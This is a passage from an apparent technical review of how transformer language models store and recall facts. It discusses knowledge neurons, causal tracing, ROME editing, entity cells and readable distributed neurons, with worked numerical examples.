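The filter removes neurons that depend on the wording, but not those that depend on the relation or the kind of answer. Every phrasing of the Azerbaijan question asks for a capital city, so a neuron that promotes capital cities in general would pass. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 may be one, since the paper lists it both for Azerbaijan's capital and for the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, who was born in Vienna, also a capital.

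Dai and colleagues then zeroed or doubled the activations of each fact's knowledge neurons and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer.

| Change to the knowledge neurons | Effect on their own fact | Effect on an unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −37.0% | −0.4% |
| Doubled | +46.4% | −0.15% |

The percentages are relative, so a 37 percent fall takes a probability of 50 percent down to about 31 percent. The result establishes that a handful of neurons has a causal influence on the model's predictions, and that it affects one fact far more than another. Some fall was expected, because the scoring method had picked these neurons for lowering the same probability when removed, so the size and selectivity of the effect are more informative. On average 63 percent of the original probability remained, so much of what the model needs to recall the fact must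 lie elsewhere. Because the comparison fact was unrelated, the test also doesn't show whether the neurons for Azerbaijan's capital help with the capital of Georgia. Later retests of knowledge neurons have examined that question.

The researchers also collected sentences from the web to see what activates these neurons. In sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, the neurons' average activation was 0.451. In sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out, it was 0.020. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the missing word was always the answer in the first group but could be any word in the second. A neuron that fires whenever a place name is missing would produce the same gap for facts about places.

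Individual sentences are better evidence. The neurons for Azerbaijan's capital had an average activation of 9.40 on a sentence calling Baku the capital and largest city, but only 0.64 on "Villa, Baku, Azerbaijan". "Baku" was the missing word in both, so the neurons respond to more than the names, but they may respond to any mention of capitals.

Finally, Dai and colleagues used the neurons to change facts. For each fact, they edited about four knowledge neurons, subtracting the old answer's token vector from each neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's token vector. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. This is also weaker evidence of storage than it may seem, because adding eight times the vector for "Rome" to a neuron's output vector will make the neuron promote "Rome" whenever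 it fires, whatever it did before.

They also tried to erase whole relations by setting to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. Perplexity on countries of citizenship rose from 28.0 to 38.3, which is far too small a change to count as erasure. Perplexity on places of birth roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, but a perplexity of 1,450 means the model hardly knew the answers before the change. The 20 neurons recur across a relation's facts, which also suggests that some of them are tied to the relation more than to any single fact.

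### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked at layers instead of single neurons. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. To find out where in the model a fact is recalled, they used a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters record the residual stream at every position after every layer.
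2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise, but at one position and after one layer they replace the stream with the recording from the clean run. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

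If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored vector carried information about the subject that the model could use. Repeating the test with vectors at different places in the model shows where such information is.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.47 percent in the corrupted one, a loss they reported as 18.6 percentage points. Two places stood out on the map. One was the last position in the prompt, in the upper layers, as expected, since the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject ("le" in "Space Needle"), in the middle layers, long before the prediction.

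To separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention layers, the researchers restored only what one type of layer had added to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored the contributions of ten neighbouring layers at once.

| What was restored | Position | Points regained |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stream after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
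| Ten MLP layers, centred on layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten attention layers, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

At the subject, the MLP layers clearly matter more than attention. But attention at the end of the prompt regains even more than the MLP layers do at the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall what the model knows about the Space Needle, and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt. We can't tell from the table alone whether attention only copies this knowledge or also does part of the recall.

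A further experiment supports the role they gave the MLP layers. They again restored the stream at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream after a low layer now helped little, while restoring it after a higher layer still worked. When they held the attention outputs instead, there was no such difference between low and higher layers. So the information about the subject in the low layers' stream is of little use until the middle MLP layers have processed it.

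That is good evidence of causal influence, and it is more specific than an ordinary ablation because it tests whether a component can restore the answer. But it doesn't show what the MLP layers compute. They might be looking up "Seattle", or they might be combining "Space", "Need" and "le" into a vector for one particular landmark, from which a later layer derives the city. Restoring their outputs would raise the probability of "Seattle" in both cases. Causal tracing also changes only activations, so it gives direct evidence about recall but not about storage.

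Some individual cases also differed from the average. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". In some low-confidence cases, no part of the subject was decisive. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, gave similar maps, but attention in the first layers was more prominent at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues noted that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those models.

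### Rewriting a fact with one change to one matrix

To test whether middle MLP layers store facts as well as help recall them, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by changing the weights in one of these layers. Their method is called rank-one model editing (ROME).

ROME uses a different version of the memory idea from Geva and colleagues, who treated each neuron as one memory with its own key. In ROME, the key is the vector a of all the activations in the layer. The value is the layer's output, Wa, where W is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. A fact about the Eiffel Tower therefore involves every neuron that is active when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and no neuron needs to hold a fact of its own.

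Suppose we want the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key a\*. The experimenters run the model on a number of texts ending in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations in layer 18 at the last token.
2. Find the new value v\*. They search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's real output at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
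3. Change W so that it returns v\* for a\*, while disturbing its response to other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹a\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wa\*) / (a\*ᵀC⁻¹a\*)

The numerator of Λ is the output we want minus the output we have. C is the sum of aaᵀ over many keys, so it records which activations are common and large. Meng and colleagues took these keys from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

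We can show how this works with a layer of two neurons and a stream of width two. The first direction in the stream stands for "Paris" and the second for "Rome". Both neurons have the output vector (1, 0), so W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The layer already maps two other landmarks to Paris, the Louvre with the key (2, 0) and the Sacré-Cœur with the key (0, 1). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 1). The layer's output for it is (2, 0), and we want (0, 2).

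- C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), because the Louvre's key contributes 2² = 4 and the Sacré-Cœur's contributes 1² = 1.
- C⁻¹a\* is therefore (0.25, 1), and its product with a\* is 1.25.
- The missing output is (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2), so Λ = (−2, 2)/1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6).
- The matrix to add has the rows (−0.4, −1.6) and (0.4, 1.6), so W′ has the rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6).

The last column below shows what happens if we leave C out of the formula.

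| Landmark | Key | Before | After the edit | After an edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Louvre | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0, 2) |
| Sacré-Cœur | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 1.6) | (0, 1) |

Both edits move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. With C, most of the change falls on the second neuron, which the existing keys use less, so the Louvre stays in Paris. The Sacré-Cœur moves to Rome with either edit, because two neurons can't give three landmarks independent answers. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which makes it much easier to change one answer without changing others.

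The edit changed the output vectors of both neurons, each by a multiple of the same vector Λ, which is what "rank one" means. In a real layer, the edit can change the output vectors of thousands of neurons at once, so a successful edit doesn't identify a neuron that holds the fact.

### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." The table gives results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL. The first column of figures shows how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, and the second shows the same for rephrased prompts. The third shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

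| Method | New answer wins | On rephrased prompts | Similar subjects intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Training one MLP layer on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. Changing the knowledge neurons hardly worked, although Dai and colleagues had some success with it in BERT. This isn't a decisive test, because Meng and colleagues used a different kind of model and another team's version of the method with its default settings. They found smaller differences on an older and easier set of questions, where the model answered 88.1 percent of rephrased questions correctly after editing with ROME and 82.1 percent after ordinary training of one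 layer.

Every method in the table changes MLP weights, so ROME's lead over the others supports its way of editing but doesn't show whether MLP layers are the right place to edit. Two other experiments provide evidence on that question. In the first, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and positions. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits made at layer 18, close to the peak in the causal tracing, carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took the match as confirmation, though later work has questioned whether tracing results predict where edits succeed.

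In the second, they edited attention weights by training the query, key and value matrices of layer 33 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model learned to repeat the statement, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still called the tower a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the model called it the symbol of Rome.

This comparison was hardly fair. The attention edit used ordinary training with a limit on the size of changes, a method that also carried over poorly to rephrased prompts when used on an MLP layer. The edit was also made at layer 33, where, by the researchers' own account, attention copies a fact that the model has already recalled. Editing attention weights in lower layers, near the subject, would have been a better comparison.

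### What a successful edit leaves unchanged

ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *But is it really in Rome*, a blog post that tests the method, gives more examples. After the Eiffel Tower edit, a prompt about Rome that doesn't name the tower still leads to the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still leads to the Eiffel Tower. An edit to where cheese comes from changed the answers for several kinds of cheese but not for "fromage", the French word for it. After an edit changed an actress's native language from French to English, the model gave the new answer when the prompt named her and the old one when it identified her by a film.

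These failures are only weak evidence against MLP storage, since a model may store the two directions of a fact separately. But they show that editing a model's fact about the Eiffel Tower has narrower effects than changing a person's belief about it.

The weaker step is inferring where a fact was stored from where a new one can be written. ROME establishes that one MLP matrix can hold a new association that works across many phrasings and leaves most similar subjects unchanged, but not that the old association was in that matrix. The search in the second step looks for any output that makes the model predict "Rome", and a strong enough output could outweigh a "Paris" that comes from other layers. Something like this probably happens, because restoring one MLP layer in the causal tracing did almost nothing and restoring ten did a lot. If ten layers contribute to "Paris" and the edit changes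 one, the new output has to outweigh what the other nine add.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact, and their next method spreads each edit over several of them. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that using more layers made edits more reliable and precise, and that editing late MLP layers worked considerably worse. According to *But is it really in Rome*, this method can make thousands of edits to one model, whereas ROME damaged a model after about ten. At least some of that damage came from ROME's original code rather than its method. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced the single edits that wrecked a model to irregularities in that code, and with a corrected version they made long series of edits without the model collapsing.

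### The same experiments on newer models

Researchers have since repeated the tracing on newer models, with broadly similar results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, MLP layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and attention where the model gives its answer. Switching off MLP layers pointed to the same early and middle layers.

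Attention's role at the subject varies more. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both MLP and attention layers mattered there in every language model it tested, while *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the effect concentrated in early attention layers in Qwen-based models. The 2026 study also found that early attention contributed in Qwen, but only secondarily.

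The idea of MLP layers as memories remains influential. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "canonical picture" in which information about the subject builds up at its last token and attention retrieves the answer from the MLP layers. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the version in which each neuron is a memory. Editing methods still build on the version in which a whole layer acts as the memory. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses as its main example a method that treats facts as key-value memories in MLP layers. The method recomputes the keys after each layer it edits, because changing one layer alters the activations in all the layers above.

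## Does each fact have neurons of its own?

Early critics of knowledge neurons objected that a model keeps most of a fact without them, since setting these neurons to zero in BERT cut the probability of the right answer by only 37 percent on average. Defenders replied that locating even the first third or so of a fact would be progress.

A third is probably too high. Scores are a better measure than probabilities because the contributions of different neurons add up in the scores. Suppose a model gives "Baku" a probability of 50 percent, and a model that had never learned the fact would give it 1 percent. The score of "Baku" would have to fall by 4.6 relative to the other words to close that gap. Cutting the probability by 37 percent, from 50 to 31.5 percent, takes a fall of only 0.78, or 17 percent of the way. Later layers may have made up for some of the damage, but much of the remaining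 83 percent probably comes from neurons and attention heads that the method didn't identify.

The critics also doubted that knowledge neurons serve only one fact. Suppressing the neurons credited with a fact, about six of BERT's 36,864, lowered the probability of an unrelated fact by 0.4 percent. If every group of six had that effect, removing a tenth of all the neurons would cut the unrelated fact's probability to about a twelfth. Google trained BERT with dropout, so it should withstand random damage better than that. Damage may not build up so evenly, but the calculation suggests that the credited neurons matter more than average for other facts too.

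The claim that facts have neurons of their own can be strong or weak. The strongest version is that each fact has one neuron used for no other fact, so removing that neuron should erase only that fact. A more moderate version is that each fact has a small set of neurons, which may overlap with the sets for other facts. Removing the set should then change the model's answer about that fact and leave most other answers unchanged. The weakest version is that a fact can depend on many neurons, as long as a person can tell what each one contributes.

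### The same neurons turn up for different questions

If the attribution method finds neurons that store facts, it should find something different when the task involves no fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT had to choose between "those" and "that", and the researchers scored its neurons by how much they contributed to the right word. The sentences covered 283 pairings of such a word with a noun, and each pairing appeared in 1,000 sentences with different surrounding words.

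The method identified neuron 2096 in layer 10 (counting from zero) for 93 percent of the pairings with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". It identified neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every pairing with "these" or "those". It never identified the first neuron for a plural pairing or the second for a singular one.

Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. It raised the probability of most singular words. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often before plural nouns. So the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, and matches the grammatical rule only roughly.

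Niu and colleagues then compared how localised grammar and facts are. One of their measures describes how similar the attribution scores are across n prompts. For each prompt, they scaled the list of all the neurons' scores to length 1. They put the lists side by side in a matrix and took its largest singular value, σ₁:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

The result is 1 if the neurons get credit in the same proportions on every prompt, and 0 if the lists have nothing in common. For two prompts with positive scores, it is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Grammar and factual relations scored in the same range on this measure and two others, and the credited neurons were in the same upper layers for both.

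The experimenter also partly chooses the number of neurons per fact. Niu and colleagues began by requiring that a neuron score well on 70 percent of the prompts, then moved this threshold in steps of five percentage points until between two and five neurons remained. Before the adjustment, the average count ranged from about 0.2 for one factual relation to 10.5 for another. The method therefore can't show that a fact has two to five neurons, because the threshold was adjusted to produce that count.

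The small-set claim can be tested, because it predicts that removing the set changes the answer. In tests of grammar, the answer mostly stays the same. In the test with "those" and "that", BERT preferred the right word in every case before the researchers edited the credited neurons and in 94.8 percent of cases afterwards. In three similar tests, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

A word's probability can change a lot while the model's answer stays the same. If "those" has a probability of 60 percent and "that" has 2 percent, cutting the probability of "those" by 40 percent, to 36 percent, still leaves it far ahead.

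Edits to knowledge neurons are not much more reliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite another team's tests of whether such edits could make a model give a new answer. On one set of questions, the edits succeeded 47.86 percent of the time in T5-XL, a Google model, and 1.66 percent in GPT-J.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their conclusion depends partly on what they mean by "knowledge". They expect a model that knows dentists treat toothache to know that dentists also treat tooth pain. When they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Another edit made the model write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", but it still used "are" after "the pilots".

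These examples show that the edits are shallow. They don't show that the original associations were shallow, since the unedited model handled "toothache" and "tooth pain" equally well. They also don't show that those associations were outside the MLP layers, since an edit can leave them in place.

The grammar result is stronger evidence against the idea that each fact has its own neurons. It suggests that the method finds neurons that promote a class of words, such as plurals or perhaps capital cities, in the case of the neuron credited for both Baku and Vienna. The result is not evidence against the broader claim that MLP layers store what the model has learned, since grammatical patterns are learned too.

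### Credit for neurons that affect everything

A neuron can also rank highly for a fact because it affects nearly every prediction. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight of the layer's 3,072 neurons were each in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the prompts. If each fact had its own neurons, the top 20 should be different for prompts about Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 came from a group of 27 neurons that Balogh had singled out by studying ordinary text, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

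Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer *rose* by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", which interferes with an answer already in the residual stream.

The softmax makes this possible even if the neurons have nothing to do with the answer. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 40 percent and "Paris" 10 percent, and some neurons add 2 to the score of "the". Without those neurons, "the" drops to about 8 percent and "Paris" rises to about 15 percent, although the score of "Paris" hasn't changed.

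Still, the result is puzzling because, under the formula that Dai and colleagues used, a neuron gets a positive score only if removing it alone lowers the probability of the right answer. Removing twenty such neurons together could raise that probability only if they interacted strongly. Alternatively, the neurons may have been ranked by the absolute value of their scores, which would put neurons that suppress the answer near the top. If so, the experiment shows that influential neurons needn't store facts, but it provides less evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues would have picked.

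Balogh also tested whether the rest of the layer, outside the named group of neurons, could supply facts. For each of 160 prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of these other neurons, strongest first, and checked which tokens the sum promoted. The right token reached the top ten for 18 prompts. These were phrases with hardly any other possible ending, such as "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. For the prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

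This layer doesn't seem to look up capitals, and no small set of neurons in it belongs to a particular fact. The result doesn't support a broader conclusion, because the model has only 124 million parameters, the attribution test used 20 prompts, and the last layer is an unusual place to look for facts. On ordinary text, Balogh counted how many of seven indicator neurons fired at each token. At least five fired on 89 percent of tokens, and in those cases the layer as a whole slightly lowered the average probability of the right token. Balogh accepts that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, and leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts or do the same job as the ones in GPT-2 small.

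### A neuron for Barack Obama

The best evidence for localisation comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), in which Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. Where Dai and colleagues varied the wording of a single fact, they kept the subject constant and varied what the prompt says about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". The paper's title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

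They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted it to z, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and gave each neuron a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score is highest for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. A neuron with an average z of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32. If its standard deviation were 8, because it responded strongly to some prompts and hardly at all to others, it would score only 8. The highest-scoring neuron in the model is the candidate cell for that name.

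Yona and colleagues did this for 200 well-known names. In Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six layers, compared with about 21 percent if they were spread evenly. This pattern alone doesn't prove much, since some neuron has to come first for every name, so they tested the candidates in two ways.

In the first test, they multiplied the cell's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation (neuron 10941 in layer 2) by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale whose baseline is the model's answers about unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. By the researchers' criteria, 131 of the 200 cells had a substantial effect on their own subject without disrupting the model.

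Multiplying by −3 does more than remove a cell, though Yona and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the cells are necessary. The multiplication adds three times the cell's usual contribution with the sign reversed, so later layers receive something like the opposite of "Obama". Setting the activation to zero might do much less harm. The test does show that the cell's output vector is specific to its subject, because the same treatment hardly affected the model's predictions about Trump.

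In the second test, the researchers replaced the name in the prompt with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at that token to their average over many names. Then they turned on the Obama cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, it got 63.3 percent right with the correct cell, and 1.8 percent with either another name's cell or no cell.

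The gap is large, and the controls scored too low for lucky guesses to explain it. The choice of the cell's strength is less convincing, because the researchers tried multipliers from 1 to 200 for each name and reported the best one. At high multipliers, the cell adds far more to the stream than it would on any real prompt. The researchers acknowledge that picking the best multiplier may make the results look too good.

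Some neurons may respond more to a word in a name than to the person or thing named. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured at the end of the name. But spelling alone can't explain the responses, because the Obama neuron ranked first for most misspellings of the name, one neuron ranked first for several versions of "FBI", and another ranked first for "Paris" in several languages.

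Yona and colleagues tested seven models and found candidate neurons in the early layers of all of them. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had nearly the same neurons as the original. The causal evidence was weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B and much less consistent in the Llama, Mistral and OLMo models. The names tested were also famous. "Paris" appears in training text far more often than the name of a minor poet, so a model may have a neuron for Paris but not for the poet.

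Even in Qwen2.5-7B, different facts about an entity share the same entity cell. Obama's cell helps the model recall his wife's name, his birthplace and his party. The cell's output vector may contain all these answers, each in a different direction of the residual stream, or it may only identify Obama, with later layers looking up the answers. Yona and colleagues favour the second view and call the cells "access points". Their tests can't distinguish between the two, since disturbing the cell would spoil recall either way.

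### Looking up an athlete's sport

A detailed attempt to trace facts through early MLP layers in another model, Pythia 2.8B, had a less clear-cut result. The task was to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

Names make a good test because their parts mean little separately. "Adam Smith" shares a token with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith", so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can attach a profession to the name. When the model reads an athlete's name, early attention layers seem to collect its parts at the last token. Early MLP layers then respond to the combination and add information about the athlete to the residual stream. After that, a simple linear readout of the stream can identify the athlete's sport.

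So far this agrees with what Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. But in Pythia, the researchers could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. Several layers improved the result step by step, and cutting the connections between them spoiled the result, so the layers were not simply repeating the same computation.

Neurons can hold facts without any neuron having a fact of its own. In a small example, three neurons respond to the names of four athletes. When active, they add 2, −1.5 and −1.5 respectively to the score for "basketball" relative to "baseball". The model answers "basketball" if the total is positive.

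| Athlete | Activations | Total | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 | Without neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three neurons hold four facts here. Neuron 2 fires for athletes A, C and D, but removing it changes the answer only for D. An experimenter might therefore call it D's knowledge neuron, even though removing neuron 3 also changes D's answer. The answer for athlete C stays correct whichever single neuron we remove, so an experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would find no neuron for C.

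A real layer has thousands of neurons and can hold many more facts in this way. The facts interfere with each other less than one might expect, because the model seldom retrieves two athletes' sports at the same token.

The lookup in Pythia may have no intermediate steps for a person to understand. Nothing about the name "Babe Ruth" implies baseball, so the model has to memorise the connection, and training could settle on any set of weights that gives the right answers. The researchers also trained small models to memorise an arbitrary label for each pair of numbers. Those models were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew every fact in them. They advised treating the early layers as a large lookup table and studying its output.

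The two results don't necessarily conflict. They come from different models, and Yona and colleagues found weaker effects outside the Qwen family. Also, most of the 1,500 athletes are much less famous than Obama. Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia, and their list of people consists mainly of rulers, religious figures, writers and entertainers, so it would help to run the search for entity cells on the athletes in both models.

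### Many neurons that a person can read

Shone and Dunlap take a position between these two. Disrupting a model's recall of a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. They therefore describe facts as "distributed" and "still readable".

They reached this view by asking what a neuron adds to the stream, as well as what makes it fire. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel makes the same easily read contribution in both cases, but an automatic description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1 percent of the time or less.

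Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Contributions from different layers can therefore add up to one factual answer, and a researcher can compare them without translating between layers.

How could a set of neurons for related concepts produce one specific fact? Suppose one neuron promotes French cities and another promotes capitals:

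| Neuron | Paris | Lyon | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cities | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Capitals | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only three candidates, the softmax would give "Paris" 79 percent. One neuron links Paris to France and the other links it to capitals, so neither contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France. "Paris" gets the highest probability because it is the only city that both neurons promote. If we remove the first neuron, "Paris" and "Brussels" tie at 47 percent each.

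Arora and colleagues found a similar division between "Texas" neurons and "say a capital" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A "say a capital" neuron also affects the answer for other states, so it does not hold just one fact about Texas.

On this view, several of the conflicting results are compatible. The neurons that researchers can describe tend to correspond to one part of a fact (its subject, relation or object). The Obama cell corresponds to a subject, the neuron that makes a model name a capital to a relation, and the "John" neuron to an object. Researchers can find any of these neurons when they use attribution methods to search for the neurons behind a fact. Each neuron will also turn up for other facts that share the same part, as the number neurons in BERT turned up for every sentence with a plural noun.

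The readable view calls for caution because "related" is a loose standard. For a question about the capital of France, neurons for France, Europe, cities, governments and the French language would all count as related. They explain why the model answers with a French city, but not necessarily why it answers Paris rather than Lyon. That choice may depend on small differences between output vectors that have similar descriptions. A stricter test would be to predict the model's answers, including wrong ones, from the descriptions alone.

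The other reason is that having to change many neurons to break a fact doesn't mean the model needs all of them to recall it. In the example with the four athletes, we have to remove both neuron 2 and neuron 3 to break the fact about C, because either one is enough to recall it. A model with several routes to an answer looks more distributed in a removal test than it would if we traced one route at a time.

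There is better evidence that neurons in general are readable than that facts are. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, though some have several unrelated roles. One neuron that usually responds to Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where it fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This doesn't show whether descriptions of a few hundred neurons would be enough to reconstruct a particular fact.

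### Would learned features do better than neurons?

Individual neurons often don't correspond neatly to single facts or concepts, so many researchers have looked for better units. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates the model's activations at each token by adding a few of them together. A feature can combine many neurons, so a fact that always activates the same 40 neurons in the same proportions could be a single feature, even though it looks distributed at the level of neurons.

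In the athlete example, the pattern (1, 1, 1) could be a feature for athlete D, and each of the other three athletes could have a feature too. There would then be four features for three neurons, as the superposition hypothesis describes. But any pattern of activations is a direction, so we can always define a direction for each fact after seeing the activations. A feature also has to be useful, for example by letting us suppress one fact without affecting others. D's pattern would do poorly here because it has a cosine of 0.82 with each of the other three patterns, so suppressing it would change the answers for other athletes.

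Balogh expects features to help where single neurons are hardest to interpret. The 27 named neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small can be understood without an autoencoder, but Balogh could not interpret the other 3,000 or so individually, and those carry the information about content. Arora and colleagues are more optimistic about MLP neurons, which they found to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This removes one of the main reasons to prefer features. Neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder is a separately trained approximation with its own errors. However, Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement, a pattern that recurs in millions of sentences, and their result may not apply to a much harder case such as a fact about one minor poet.

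Comparisons between neurons and features also depend on what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria: a unit might have to fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect a concept reliably, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron does badly on coherence of inputs, because a password cracker and a Gospel have little in common, but well on causal role, because it adds the same name each time. Ranking units by their inputs could therefore favor features while ranking them by their effects favors neurons, even if researchers agree about how the model works.

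Both approaches may fail on isolated pieces of memorised text. Some language models can reproduce canary strings, which are unique random strings that people put in documents to check later whether a model trained on them. A large autoencoder would probably learn a feature for a well-known name like Michael Jordan, because the name occurs often and with varied information around it, but a random string has no related concepts for its neurons to represent.

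## How much of a fact do attention weights carry?

Attention heads could look up facts as well as move them, since a head's value and output matrices could turn "France" into "Paris". Attention weights make up about a third of a standard transformer's parameters. In the account that developed from work on knowledge neurons and ROME, however, MLP layers look up facts and attention carries the results to the end of the prompt. It is hard to tell how often heads look up facts, because a head that looks up an answer can have the same effect on the prediction as a head that forwards one.

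### A capital city in one attention head

The simplest case is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, since only its heads can connect one word of a prompt with another. Given "France has as its capital", such a model can predict "Paris" if it has learned a skip-trigram, which is a rule linking an earlier token ("France"), the current token ("capital") and the next token ("Paris"). Any number of other tokens can come between the first two.

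A head holds the rule in two halves. Its query and key matrices link "capital" to "France", and its value and output matrices link "France" to "Paris". The two links multiply:

added to the score of "Paris" = A × (u · OVt)

Here A is the score for "France" in the attention pattern, t is the token vector of "France", V and O are the value and output matrices, and u is the vector the model uses at the end to score "Paris".

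Suppose the dot product of query and key is 4 for "France" and 0 for each of the other four tokens. The softmax then gives A = 54.6/(54.6 + 4), or 0.93. If u · OVt is 5, the head adds 4.7 to the score of "Paris". When the prompt ends in "language" instead, the query is different. If its dot product with the key of "France" is 0, A falls to 0.2 and the head adds only 1.0. Another head could do the same for languages:

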